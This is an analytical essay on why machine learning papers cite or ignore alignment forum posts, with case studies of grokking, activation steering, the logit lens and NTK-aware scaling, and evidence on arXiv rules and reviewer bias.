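The scope is narrow too. The editors want claims that would still matter without any particular model or dataset. They reject without review most interpretability results that only report what someone found in a model, along with position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. They welcome negative results, but would probably reject DeepMind's notes on sparse autoencoders, because the notes report how one technique performed on particular models. Much of the forum research that machine learning papers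 already cite also reports findings about particular models. The journal is more likely to help theoretical work, which has fewer venues.

The Alignment Journal opened to all submissions in October 2026, after a period when it accepted them by invitation. Its website lists eight senior editors and at least one paper under review. It will take years to learn whether its articles attract more citations than similar work on the forums. That comparison will have to account for how the editors select papers, because they intend to accept work that is unusually valuable to some researchers, and such work would attract citations anywhere.

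### Checking, backing and being the only source

Researchers may cite a text because someone outside checked it, because a well-known institution backs it, or because nobody else can supply what it contains. Distill articles, company posts and forum posts differ enough to compare.

| Source | Outside review before publication | Company behind it | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distill research articles | Usually | Sometimes, through the authors' jobs | Original results |
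| Transformer Circuits articles | No formal review | Anthropic | Original results |
| GPT-2 report | No | OpenAI | The only full account of how OpenAI built the model |
| *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* | No | Thinking Machines | An original diagnosis that others can test |
| Jordan's Muon post | No | None | An original method |
| DeepMind's notes on LessWrong | No | Google DeepMind | Original results |
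| ICLR blog posts | Yes | None required | Often a new view of published work |

Of all the factors, whether a text was checked explains the least about why papers cite it. The GPT-2 report and the Muon post became standard references without such checks, and the interpretability review doesn't cite Distill clearly more often than Transformer Circuits. Excluding self-citations, the review cites about as many forum posts as Distill articles. Distill's much higher citation rate per article is probably due to its subject matter.

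Institutional backing is harder to rule out as a reason for citation, because companies usually have both the famous name and the facts. The best counterexample is Muon, which Jordan published on a personal site and DeepSeek still cited. But a company's name must help people find a post, and it may reassure reviewers who have never heard of the authors. Comparing Anthropic's short updates with similar forum posts would be one way to measure this.

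Original or exclusive content is the explanation that best fits these citations. This isn't surprising, because most of the cited texts are well known, and a text with nothing new would rarely become well known. The explanation also covers two reasons for citing. Researchers cite the Muon post to credit the person who proposed the method, and still do so after others have tested it. They cite a model report for facts that only the company has, and would have less reason to cite it if an independent audit published better information.

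Forum posts can be original, but they seldom contain exclusive facts about a widely used model. A post with a new experiment is in much the same position as the Muon post, and a lack of formal review shouldn't count heavily against it if readers can repeat the experiment. A post that makes a general argument is harder to justify citing, because readers can't test the argument by running code and can easily cite a paper instead if one makes a similar argument.

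## When the same work appears in two places

The Muon post and an obscure forum post differ in method, author and subject as well as venue. These differences shrink when the same people publish the same work twice, because most of the content and the authors' standing stay the same. Only a few such cases are well documented, but they show what happens to a forum post's citations once researchers can cite a paper, or a copy on another site, instead.

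### From a forum post on grokking to a conference paper

In grokking, a small neural network memorises its training examples, fails on all others for a long time, and then abruptly starts getting the others right. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) tried to explain this by working out exactly what one such network had learned. They posted their analysis, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, on the Alignment Forum on 15 August 2022. A rewritten version appeared five months later as a paper, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023).

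The network's task is addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap round to 0 after 112, like hours on a clock after 12. So 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right, but needed about 10,000 passes through the training data before it could add the other pairs.

Its method also resembles a clock. If the numbers 0 to 112 sit evenly round a circle, each one corresponds to an angle, and turning by the angle for a and then by the angle for b lands on the right answer, with the wrap-around included. The network effectively gives each candidate answer c a score:

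score(c) = the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

Every cosine equals 1 when c is correct. A single slow wave barely separates the correct answer from the next number. With k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.998. With all five waves weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the next number about −2. When the researchers removed these five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. When they removed all the others instead, its performance improved slightly.

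Nanda had already worked out this algorithm for the post, so the two versions share their central result, but the framing and the amount of evidence changed. The post's main claim was that grokking is closely related to phase changes, which are sudden improvements in some ability during training, and it gave examples from several small tasks. The paper argues that the suddenness is misleading. It tracks the network's error through training when it can use only the five frequencies, and its error on the training examples when it can't use them. Both measures show the clock-like method forming long before the network does well on new sums. The network memorises for about 1,400 passes, builds the method until about 9,400, and removes the memorised answers by about 14,000, with the jump in accuracy coming in this last stage.

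Three more researchers joined for the paper. Lawrence Chan did much of the writing and tested whether the results held for small networks with different random seeds, designs and prime numbers. Jess Smith ran more of these experiments. Jacob Steinhardt, of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested framing the work around progress measures. ICLR put the paper in the top 25% of those it accepted.

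In a self-review posted under *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda wrote that submitting to ICLR had made the work "more citable" and its writing, ideas and experiments much better and clearer, though he credited the improvements largely to Chan. He regretted that some of the more interesting speculation had ended up in an appendix. He guessed that academic publication accounted for less than half of the work's effect in attracting people to the field, and thought that going viral on Twitter had done much more to make people aware of it.

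### Two rejections by arXiv

Before the new paper, Nanda tried to put the post itself on arXiv. In 2022 he printed it to a PDF, by his own account very crudely, and submitted it, but arXiv rejected it. He then paid someone about $200 to convert it to LaTeX, the typesetting system that most machine learning papers use. arXiv rejected that version too, without giving a reason.

Other researchers found this surprising. One blamed the formatting, reporting that Thomas Dietterich, then an arXiv moderator, had apparently had a positive impression of the analysis itself. Formatting is a reasonable guess for the first rejection but a weaker one for the second. Another user had formatted a Word document to look like LaTeX, printed it to a PDF and had no trouble. A post can still read like a blog post in LaTeX, and the moderators may have reacted to the tone or structure.

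arXiv accepted the rewritten paper on 12 January 2023. By then the work had more evidence, a conventional structure and an author at a major university, so its acceptance doesn't show which of these the earlier submissions had lacked. One LessWrong user claimed that the moderators particularly dislike independent researchers. David Manheim, who has put several alignment papers on arXiv, replied that he had submitted without an affiliation and never had a problem. He added that one of his accepted papers was "poorly researched garbage".

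### Which version later papers cite

The rejections meant that for 150 days, anyone who wanted to cite the work had to cite a forum post or the code notebook behind it. Two papers from this period cite the post by its Alignment Forum address.

The earlier is *Omnigrok*, by Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark, which first appeared in October 2022. They took their experimental set-up from the post, including the modulus of 113 and the size of the network, and used it to show that grokking almost disappears if the overall size of the network's weights is held constant. They also list six attempts to explain grokking, which they call "formal or informal". Three are preprints, two are on the Alignment Forum and one is on Beren Millidge's personal blog, and nothing in the discussion treats the forum sources as weaker. They conclude that their own results support both forum explanations and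 two of the preprints, and don't necessarily rule out the other two.

The other is *Interpretability in the Wild*, from November 2022, which traces how GPT-2 works out who receives something in a sentence such as "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". Steinhardt co-wrote both this paper and the grokking paper, and the acknowledgements thank Nanda and Chan for feedback, so its authors hardly needed the forum's reputation to judge the post. Even the *Omnigrok* team had some connection to Nanda, who had recommended a video of Michaud's in the comments under the post.

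Six later papers all cite the paper version:

- *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), which finds that some networks learn modular addition by a different method.
- *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the subfield.
- *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024).
- *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024).
- *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which explains how the clock-like features emerge during training.
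- *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026).

Two papers cited the post before the paper version existed, and six cited the paper version afterwards. These eight came from searches for the post's title and related topics, so they aren't a random sample. Some later papers may cite the post as well or instead.

As with the early post on sparse autoencoders and probes, the switch to citing the paper needn't reflect distrust of the post, because the paper has more experiments, is written more clearly and is easier to find. Nanda also added a note at the top of the post saying that a significantly updated version was on arXiv and had appeared at ICLR, so anyone who opens the post learns at once that there is a better version to cite. The paper's reference list includes blog posts by Millidge and Steinhardt but not this one, so someone who starts from the paper may never hear of the post.

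*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* is a more useful comparison because its reference list includes both work that has a paper and work that has only a post. It cites the ICLR paper for the work on grokking. It also cites several Alignment Forum posts, among them Nanda's annotated reading list and a 2023 post he wrote with colleagues at Google DeepMind. The review clearly doesn't exclude forum posts, so the simplest explanation is that it cites the paper if there is one and the post if there isn't.

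The later authors probably didn't choose the paper because it was peer reviewed either. Two of the six, *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* and *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, give only the paper's arXiv number, although both came out at least a year after ICLR 2023. This may just be a habit of copying arXiv's BibTeX entry, but authors who wanted a peer-reviewed source would presumably have named the conference.

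A paper version can greatly reduce the post's citation count. The post was the only version available for five of the 50 months from August 2022 to October 2026. If citations had come at a steady rate and had all gone to the paper once it was available, the post would have received only about a tenth of them. The true share could be smaller, because new work usually takes a while to attract citations. Jordan didn't write a paper on Muon, so the Muon post's count wasn't reduced in this way.

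One could distinguish a preference for papers from a preference for better evidence by looking for citations of the ICLR paper for something that only the post contains. An author who cites the paper this way chose it because it is a paper, or didn't read either version carefully.

### Activation steering and an ambiguous citation

The second case began in May 2023 with a LessWrong post, *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector*, by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it or changing the user's prompt. As a model reads text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers ran the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They then added the difference while the model was working on something else:

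new activations = old activations + c × (activations for "Love" − activations for "Hate")

The number c sets the strength of the effect. The unmodified model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with an insult. With the "Love" vector added, its continuation described the other person as beautiful.

In August 2023 the team released a preprint, *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023). Their announcement, *ActAdd Steering Language Models Without Optimization*, describes it as the GPT-2 work written up as a full paper with "a few systematic tests" added. This is closer to a direct conversion of a post into a paper than the grokking paper was. A note on the original post now points to the preprint.

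The preprint later became *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), with another author and newer models. In one version of the abstract, Turner and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results. They withdraw the claim in a version labelled ICLR 2025, hosted by co-author Gavin Leech, because stronger methods had come out in the meantime. On a standard set of prompts, steering reduced the average toxicity score from 0.127 to 0.101, while the best rival reached 0.090. On text from a notoriously abusive message board, steering reduced the score only from 0.323 to 0.305, against 0.205 for the best rival, and made the output much less fluent.

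Three later papers describe the method and credit it to "Turner et al." with the year 2023: *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) and *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). Both the post and the preprint date from 2023 and have Turner as first author, so only the entry in the reference list can show which version is meant. From the in-text citation alone, the three papers can't be firmly counted for either version.

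The first of them contains conflicting clues. It uses the preprint's name for the method, Activation Addition, but it also says that the method "was only tested on GPT-2-XL", which fits the post well but not the later versions of the preprint. Turner is a co-author of this paper too, so even a clear entry would be weak evidence about how strangers judge the post.

In a larger study, this ambiguity would lead a program that reads only the text of papers to treat the post, the early preprint and the retitled one as one source. That would also hide a difference in content, since a researcher who cites the first preprint for strong results is citing a claim its authors later gave up.

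### A LessWrong post and a Reddit post without a paper

Some posts become standard references before anyone writes a paper about them, or without their author ever writing one. The best-known example from the alignment forums is nostalgebraist's post on the logit lens, published on LessWrong in August 2020.

A language model turns its final activations into a prediction by multiplying them by a matrix with one row for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The logit lens, which takes a few lines of code, applies the same step to the activations of earlier layers to get provisional predictions. For many prompts, these begin as nonsense, become plausible in the middle layers and then settle on the final answer.

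Nostalgebraist never turned the post into a paper, but other researchers published an improved method, the tuned lens, in 2023. It trains a small correction for each layer, because the original method can give misleading results in some models. The researchers credited nostalgebraist's post for the basic idea, as later papers on Muon credit Jordan. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* lists an Alignment Forum entry dated August 2020 between its entries for Ngo and Olah. That entry is almost certainly nostalgebraist's post.

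One success doesn't rule out a credibility problem for alignment forums. Reddit can serve as a control, because it works much like LessWrong but has no special connection with AI safety. In June 2023 the user bloc97 described NTK-aware scaling in LocalLLaMA, a Reddit community for people who run language models on their own computers.

The method lets a model read longer texts than it saw in training. Many models keep track of a word's position by rotating pairs of numbers, and each pair turns at its own speed. The fast pairs distinguish neighbouring words, and the slow ones distinguish distant parts of the text. An earlier method for handling a text four times as long slowed every pair down by a factor of four, which blurred the difference between neighbours. NTK-aware scaling slows the slowest pair by the full factor and leaves the fastest alone. It does this by changing one constant, the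 base b that determines all the speeds:

new b = b × s^(d/(d − 2))

Here s is the factor by which the text gets longer and d is the number of values rotated. With the common settings of b = 10,000 and d = 128, a fourfold extension raises the base to about 40,900. Anyone with a suitable model could try this within minutes, and many Reddit users did.

Machine learning papers soon cited the Reddit post. Alibaba's first technical report on its Qwen models, from September 2023, credits the method to the username "bloc97" and cites the YaRN paper, which had appeared a few weeks earlier, for a later refinement. Bloc97 is Bowen Peng, the first author of YaRN, which came out about two months after the Reddit post. YaRN cites the post, whereas the grokking paper did not cite its own predecessor.

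| | Logit lens | NTK-aware scaling |
|---|---|---|
| First published | LessWrong, August 2020 | Reddit, June 2023 |
| Author's name on the post | nostalgebraist | bloc97 |
| What it offers | A way to inspect a model | A way to extend a model's context |
| How readers can check it | A few lines of code | One changed constant |
| Paper by the same author | None | YaRN, about two months later |

Neither post had an editor or a real name attached, and the one on a forum associated with worries about AI catastrophe did no worse than the one on a forum without that association. This is evidence against the strong claim that researchers won't cite an alignment forum post for a useful technique. The comparison can't show whether they are somewhat less willing to cite one, because the two methods serve different groups of researchers and the logit lens had almost three more years to collect citations.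 YaRN will also have taken some citations that would otherwise have gone to the Reddit post, so a simple count would probably overstate how well the LessWrong post did by comparison. Both posts, like the Muon post, are also famous successes, so they can't show how often such posts go uncited.

### One text at two addresses

When a writer publishes the same text on a personal blog and a forum, quality can't explain why a citing author cites one version rather than the other. Such cases should be the best test of how people see the two sites, but the few available examples are weaker evidence than they first appear.

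Steinhardt's essay *More Is Different for AI*, which argues that larger models can behave in qualitatively new ways, appeared both on his blog, Bounded Regret, and on the forums. The grokking paper by Nanda and colleagues cites the essay in its first sentence and gives the blog's address. But Steinhardt co-authored that paper and would naturally prefer his own site. Nanda, who posts on the forums very often, had no objection to the blog, but the choice doesn't suggest that he or anyone else thought less of the forum.

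*Omnigrok*, by contrast, cites the forum version. It takes one of its explanations of grokking from the *Alignment Newsletter*, which Rohin Shah emailed to subscribers and also posted on the forums, and the reference gives the Alignment Forum address. Nobody on the *Omnigrok* team wrote the newsletter, so this citation is better evidence than the Steinhardt one of how people cite work that isn't their own. The team may have copied the address of the page they found first.

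Two citations, one for each side, can't establish a preference. The writers' own choices are sometimes clearer. In *Interlude*, a short notice on his personal blog about the grokking work, Nanda wrote that the blog "isn't really the best place to host technical write-ups" and sent readers elsewhere. Turner keeps a full copy of the steering post on his own website. A larger study could collect texts with copies in both places and exclude citations by the writer or close colleagues. It would also need to record which copy ranked higher in a web search, since authors are likely to cite the one they find first.

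### What it costs to turn a post into a paper

If a paper version attracts most of the later citations, writers have a reason to produce one. Rewriting a post as a paper usually takes much longer than submitting it, although advice to do so often makes the work sound trivial. According to a mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv, submitting a finished LaTeX paper can take less than 15 minutes.

The best figures on how long it takes to turn a post into a paper concern a post by Issa Rice about why people work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal decision-maker would behave. Rice estimated that the post took less than 20 hours to write, because most of the reading and thinking had happened during an earlier project. Rice then logged 89 hours converting it to a paper, and Manheim, who worked on the conversion with Rice, estimated that he spent another 20 to 60. The total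 is between 109 and 149 hours, more than five times as long as the post took.

Manheim considered the extra writing, figures and citations valuable, but saw little substantive benefit in adopting a more scholarly style or struggling with margins and diagrams in LaTeX. A conversion therefore changes the content as well as the format. If the paper then gets more citations than the post would have, some of the difference should be attributed to the 100 or so hours of additional work.

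| Work | Cost of the paper version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grokking post, converted directly | About $200 for LaTeX | arXiv rejected it |
| Grokking post, rewritten | Three more authors and new experiments | Accepted by arXiv and ICLR |
| Rice's post on agent foundations | 109 to 149 hours | On arXiv |
| *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* | About 100 hours | On arXiv, with about 57 citations by August 2022 |
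| *Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* | Payment to a helper who wrote conversion scripts | arXiv rejected it, so the author used another server |

The paper on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it, also began as a forum post, by Scott Garrabrant. Manheim turned it into a paper and thought the extra exposure very worthwhile. But by August 2022, Google had indexed no citations of his two more recent conversions, one of them Rice's post, roughly a year after they appeared, so an author who puts in 100 hours can't count on being cited.

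Leech records spending 190 hours on the activation steering preprint. His figure isn't comparable with Rice's, because it covers new experiments as well as writing, and Leech was one of six authors. It does suggest how much effort can go into a paper even when it began as a detailed post.

Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, suggested as a rule of thumb that work that took less than about 300 hours probably shouldn't go on arXiv. Rice's paper would fall well short of that, even counting the conversion, but arXiv accepted it. The rule is better read as advice about what arXiv's readers deserve than as a prediction of what its moderators will accept.

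### What arXiv will now accept

arXiv has tightened its rules since these conversions. On 31 October 2025, its computer science section announced that it would accept review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Workshop reviews generally aren't enough. arXiv said that it had never officially accepted either type and that moderators had let them in at their discretion, but that it was now receiving far too many, including large numbers written with language models.

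The announcement mainly shuts out posts that argue for a view about AI risk, survey a research area or set out an agenda, and Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* is a typical example. It doesn't affect posts that report an experiment, like Nanda and Lieberum's, or a new method, like activation steering. In 2022 a forum user recommended Ngo's piece for arXiv, and Hendrycks suggested submitting conceptual pieces to arXiv's category for computers and society. That category belongs to the computer science section, so the same piece would now have to pass peer review elsewhere first. Joe Carlsmith's long report on the risk from power-seeking AI reached arXiv more than a year after it was first published, but well before the rule changed.

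Newcomers also need an endorsement the first time they submit to a field on arXiv. An academic email address used to be enough in many cases, but since January 2026 it only counts if the author already has a paper on arXiv in that field. Everyone else must find an established arXiv author to endorse them personally. Nanda or Turner could easily meet this condition. It is harder for an independent writer with a good first experiment and no contacts, the kind of person most likely to begin on a forum. A co-author with a publication record can solve the problem.

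These rules will make posts without a paper version harder to compare with posts that have one. Some writers never tried to convert a post because they didn't think it deserved 100 hours of work. Others tried and failed, or wrote a careful argument of a type that arXiv no longer accepts without prior peer review. Citation counts for posts without a paper version will therefore combine weak work with good work that couldn't be published elsewhere. Anyone using these counts to measure distrust of the forums will have to find out why each post has no paper version.

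## Whether readers trust forum posts less

When researchers have relied on a forum post and found no paper that reports the same work, whether they cite the post depends partly on what they think of the forum and partly on what reviewers are likely to think of it.

### What people say about the forums

In 2022 an alignment researcher urged colleagues to put their best posts on arXiv, arguing partly that a conference paper looks more credible if it cites arXiv instead of a forum. This is a claim about how reviewers react to citations. If every author left out posts they admired because they feared objections, posts would lose citations even if nobody distrusted them.

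Another supporter of the idea wanted to share work without seeming to belong to a slightly odd group. A former research consultant supported it because of a problem with indexing rather than distrust. The consultant used to summarise evidence for companies and governments, and said that such summaries almost always left out anything that Google Scholar and similar databases didn't index.

David Krueger, a machine learning professor, made a broader case in *Publish or perish*. He retold several conversations in which safety researchers outside universities and the big companies said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy to learn. Krueger thought they were overlooking people with valuable expertise, and suggested that funders insist on work that outsiders can read. His argument would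 hold even if machine learning researchers had no prejudice against the forums and just never visited them.

Steven Byrnes, who applies neuroscience to alignment, disagreed. He argued that academics evidently read blogs, since many peer-reviewed papers come with a blog post for a wider audience. He had published no peer-reviewed alignment papers in two years of full-time work, but believed that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than if he had spent that time writing papers. Authors he contacted sometimes told him he might be the first person besides collaborators and referees to read their paper closely. David Manheim replied that Byrnes was unusually proactive and had a PhD, and that people without one struggle to be taken seriously if they have no formal publications. Byrnes was also describing readership, and a neuroscientist can know his ideas without citing them.

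Academics have also described outright suspicion. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares it to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger says in the same article that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". In a forum comment, he said one reason for the low opinion of LessWrong was that its users had endorsed arguments that depend on unstated assumptions, such as that AIs will be rational agents. He said machine learning researchers noticed this and concluded that these users were at the peak of "mount stupid", where confidence is highest and knowledge lowest. Transformer gets most of its funding from a major funder of AI safety, so it has no obvious motive to exaggerate the suspicion. But the article quotes only a few people, and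 Saphra also calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in universities now.

Transformer also reports that researchers in natural language processing are frustrated that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the mainstream venues and reinvent existing methods. A forum post could receive fewer citations for two reasons. Readers may see its missing references as a sign of careless work and trust it less. They may also know the older paper that introduced the method and cite that because it came first.

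In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe the AI safety community from outside, examining its web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that the community's recruitment and research reinforce each other, and that its moral convictions have fused with its claims to knowledge. A reader who agreed would probably be more sceptical of the community's forum posts, but would have the same reason to be sceptical of its members' conference papers. When someone shared the paper's abstract on LessWrong, a user complained that it was hard to read and had no clear main point, which suggests that academic writing can put off forum users just as forum posts can put off academics.

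### A dispute over Hadfield-Menell's work

The forum post *Arguing about LessWrong's engagement with external academic* collects a long Twitter argument between Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an academic who works on AI safety, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Hadfield-Menell said that the community seemed designed to keep out people with different intellectual commitments. His main example was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which he had helped introduce in 2016. CIRL describes a robot that tries to satisfy a person's preferences without initially knowing what they are.

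Hadfield-Menell had worked through what he called the community's "weird jargon-y literature" before publishing. He meant CIRL as a precise language for discussing alignment problems, but people in the community kept attacking it as a failed solution. He guessed that at least four in five trained researchers who try to engage with LessWrong have a similar experience.

Habryka answered that LessWrong had more than 100 posts and 500 comments about CIRL, and that critics were responding to much bolder public claims by Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper. Hadfield-Menell agreed that he had never posted on the site to correct the misunderstanding. Lawrence Chan, who had worked at Russell's research centre, thought the typical commenter probably hadn't read the paper. He also said it was embarrassing how rarely conference reviewers understood the difference between a framework and a solution.

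The dispute is about how the forums treat academic work, whereas a credibility discount is about how academics treat forum posts. But the dispute suggests one way a discount could arise. Hadfield-Menell kept his distance from the community afterwards, and researchers who do so may not read posts they would otherwise have cited. A study of authors who had already read a post would miss those lost citations.

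Hadfield-Menell was just as harsh about Ryan Carey's response to CIRL, saying that it wouldn't pass peer review and shouldn't. That response was a paper, so he can't have been objecting to the forum format. If academics distrust the community or its arguments, moving a post to arXiv may not make them trust it much more.

### Objections that apply to every blog

In May 2018 Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, remarked on Twitter that papers in his fields tended to cite other papers even when better blog posts existed. He got 240 replies, and concluded that people avoided citing blogs mainly because links don't last and posts aren't peer reviewed. He didn't count how many people gave each reason, and the replies came from whoever happened to see his tweet.

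Broken links and a lack of peer review also affect sources other than alignment forums. Links to personal blogs may well break sooner, and the preprints that machine learning papers routinely cite are often unreviewed too.

Ito thought that the informal groups who review preprints were doing much the same thing as bloggers who discuss and link to each other's posts. He also tried to remove some practical obstacles on his own blog. He added a "cite" button and began crediting people who had helped with a post, because a paper usually makes it clearer who did what. It annoyed him that the standard APA format for citing a blog post labels it "[Blog post]" and omits the blog's name, except in the address. A LessWrong post and a post on a famous engineer's site look almost the same in that format, so a reader who objects to such a reference on sight is probably objecting to blogs in general.

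Writers with no connection to alignment make the same complaint as forum users. *Publish or Vanish* reports that related work doesn't cite the blog posts and demonstration videos its writer had been publishing for years: "It's like they never happened." It still recommends papers to students, partly because someone who studies a paper closely can get ten times more information from it than from a slide deck. If this is right, part of the preference for papers is a preference for more detail. The writer's experience also fits the view of Distill's editors that conservative institutions undervalue web articles wherever they appear.

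Any argument that readers trust alignment forums less than other informal sources must therefore be based on the other complaints, about overconfidence, jargon and a resemblance to a religious movement. These complaints evidently don't always prevent citation, since nostalgebraist's LessWrong post became a standard reference, much as bloc97's Reddit post did.

### How machine learning researchers rated eight safety texts

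The closest thing to a direct measurement is a small pilot study from 2022. The organisers picked authors at random from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences and asked them to read or watch eight short introductions to AI safety. The same group of about 28 people rated all eight. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it. The organisers then combined the three ratings into one ranking.

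| Place | Author | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | First part of a blog series |
| 2–3 | Vael Gates | Talk |
| 2–3 | Sam Bowman | Blog post |
| 4–5 | John Schulman | Alignment Forum post |
| 4–5 | Stuart Russell | Short online essay |
| 6 | Paul Christiano | Talk |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | Guest essay on a blog |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith | Talk based on a long report |

Steinhardt's blog series ranked above Schulman's forum post, but this is weak evidence that readers trust forum posts less. Cotra's essay also appeared on a blog and came second to last, and the gap between it and Steinhardt's series was larger than the gap between Steinhardt's series and Schulman's post. On agreement, which is probably the closest of the three measures to trust, Schulman's post tied with Bowman's blog post and was behind only Steinhardt's series.

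The texts differed in too many other ways for the study to isolate the effect of venue. Steinhardt wrote as a machine learning researcher about how larger models develop new behaviour, while Cotra and Carlsmith argued more directly that advanced AI could be catastrophic. In written comments, researchers often criticised a philosophical approach, a focus on existential risk, and speculation without empirical evidence. They also wanted to hear from AI researchers. The organisers concluded that researchers preferred the more technical texts, mostly written by machine learning researchers for their peers. That preference could explain the whole ranking even if venue had no effect.

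The materials also varied in length. The organisers had chosen fairly short ones, but Gates's talk took 48 minutes and Carlsmith's 37, though people could read a transcript instead. The organisers set the order of the readings, so an early text may have affected opinions of later ones. The sample included only one forum post, so nobody can separate reactions to the forum from reactions to Schulman's arguments. A researcher can also enjoy an introduction without needing it for a paper, and the study did not measure willingness to cite.

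The organisers had the impression that people in effective altruism liked the texts by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith, but these took the last three places in the ranking. If alignment researchers judge the forums by the posts they like best, they may expect more citations than other readers would give those posts, wherever they were published.

### What a name does to a reviewer's judgement

Hadfield-Menell and Habryka also disagreed about whether academics judge work separately from its author. Hadfield-Menell said that doing so was a basic norm that computer scientists mostly followed, while Habryka thought that academics obviously didn't do this in practice. Experiments on peer review mostly support Habryka.

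*Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. Each of 500 submissions went to four reviewers, two of whom could see who had written the paper. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by about 1.6 for papers by famous authors or from top universities, and by about 2.1 for papers from top companies. If a paper had a 50% chance of a positive recommendation from a reviewer who couldn't see the names, its chance with one who could would be about 62% for the first group and 68% for papers from top companies.

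*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a finance paper by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and the little-known Sabiou Inoua. The researchers invited more than 3,300 people to review it and varied which author's name, if any, they saw. Of those who wrote a report, 23% recommended rejection when they saw only Smith's name, 48% when they saw no name, and 65% when they saw only Inoua's. The text was identical, so the difference must come from the name. More people also agreed to review the paper when it carried Smith's name, which suggests that reputation affects what people read as well as how they judge it.

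These results show that experts can judge the same text differently depending on a label, which makes a venue discount more plausible, but they don't show how large it would be. Unlike a famous author's record, which is evidence about that author's next paper, a forum's name is evidence about thousands of writers of very different ability. Reviewers also have to recommend a decision on a whole paper, whereas an author who needs a result for one sentence can check just that result or leave it out.

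In *Caution, Preprint!*, Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle (2022) showed members of the public research findings labelled as preprints or as peer-reviewed articles. People found the two equally credible until they read a short explanation of peer review, after which they trusted preprints less. The label affected only people who knew what it meant. Machine learning researchers know what a preprint is, but many may have no opinion of the Alignment Forum, so they could trust a forum post no less than a blog post.

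### Citation within social circles

People tend to cite work they hear about from colleagues, so they can seem to distrust a forum post when they just haven't come across it. In an invented example, a forum post covers the subject of 1,000 papers, 100 by people who know the forum's writers and 900 by people who don't. The first group finds the post while writing half of its papers and the second while writing 2%, and both groups cite the post in half of the papers where they find it. The first group then cites it in 25 papers (25%) and the second in 9 (1%), although both trust it equally. In the interpretability review's list, two thirds of the forum posts had an author who also worked on the review, which shows how strong personal connections can be.

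Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured a related separation between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. In 6,442 papers on either topic from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, 83.1% of co-authorship ties were between two people in the same field. Only 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields.

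The 83.1% figure probably overstates the separation. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers, and 51% of those with at least two papers had worked on both safety and ethics. The 83.1% figure seems to leave these people out. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties stayed within their own field, and the three percentages are exactly consistent if the calculation includes only people who worked on one subject.

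The study also examines a different boundary from the one between forum users and the rest of machine learning. It covers co-authorship and leaves out preprints and forum posts. Roytburg and Miller deliberately avoided citations, which they considered a noisy and imperfect sign of how other researchers receive a work. Still, researchers who rarely write papers with people across a boundary probably hear less about what those people post online.

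Social circles and distrust can also reinforce each other. A researcher who thinks the community is strange may not make friends in it, and so may hear of fewer good posts that might change that opinion. A survey could partly separate the two effects by asking authors which posts they read while writing a paper, and why they didn't cite the ones they left out.

### When distrust would be reasonable

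Some distrust of forum posts may be justified. Manheim, who writes both papers and posts, thought reviewers would quickly find serious flaws in much forum work because it repeats research the writers don't know about or is not fully thought through. Krueger objected when other users described academic standards as hoops to jump through, arguing that the standards are valuable to the people who rely on them.

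A reader who can't check everything has to start from how reliable a kind of source usually is. Suppose 10% of forum posts and 40% of preprints on some subject are sound. A reader who skims the texts approves 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. A reader who checks them carefully approves 95% of the sound ones and 2% of the unsound ones. The table shows the chance that an approved text is sound.

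| | Forum post | Preprint |
|---|---|---|
| After a quick skim | 31% | 73% |
| After a careful check | 84% | 97% |

A reader skimming the forum posts would approve 80 of the 100 sound posts and 180 of the 900 unsound ones, so 80 of the 260 approved posts would be sound. These percentages are also invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Under these assumptions, a busy reader who skimmed a preprint and a forum post would be right to trust the preprint more, but most of the difference would disappear after a careful check.

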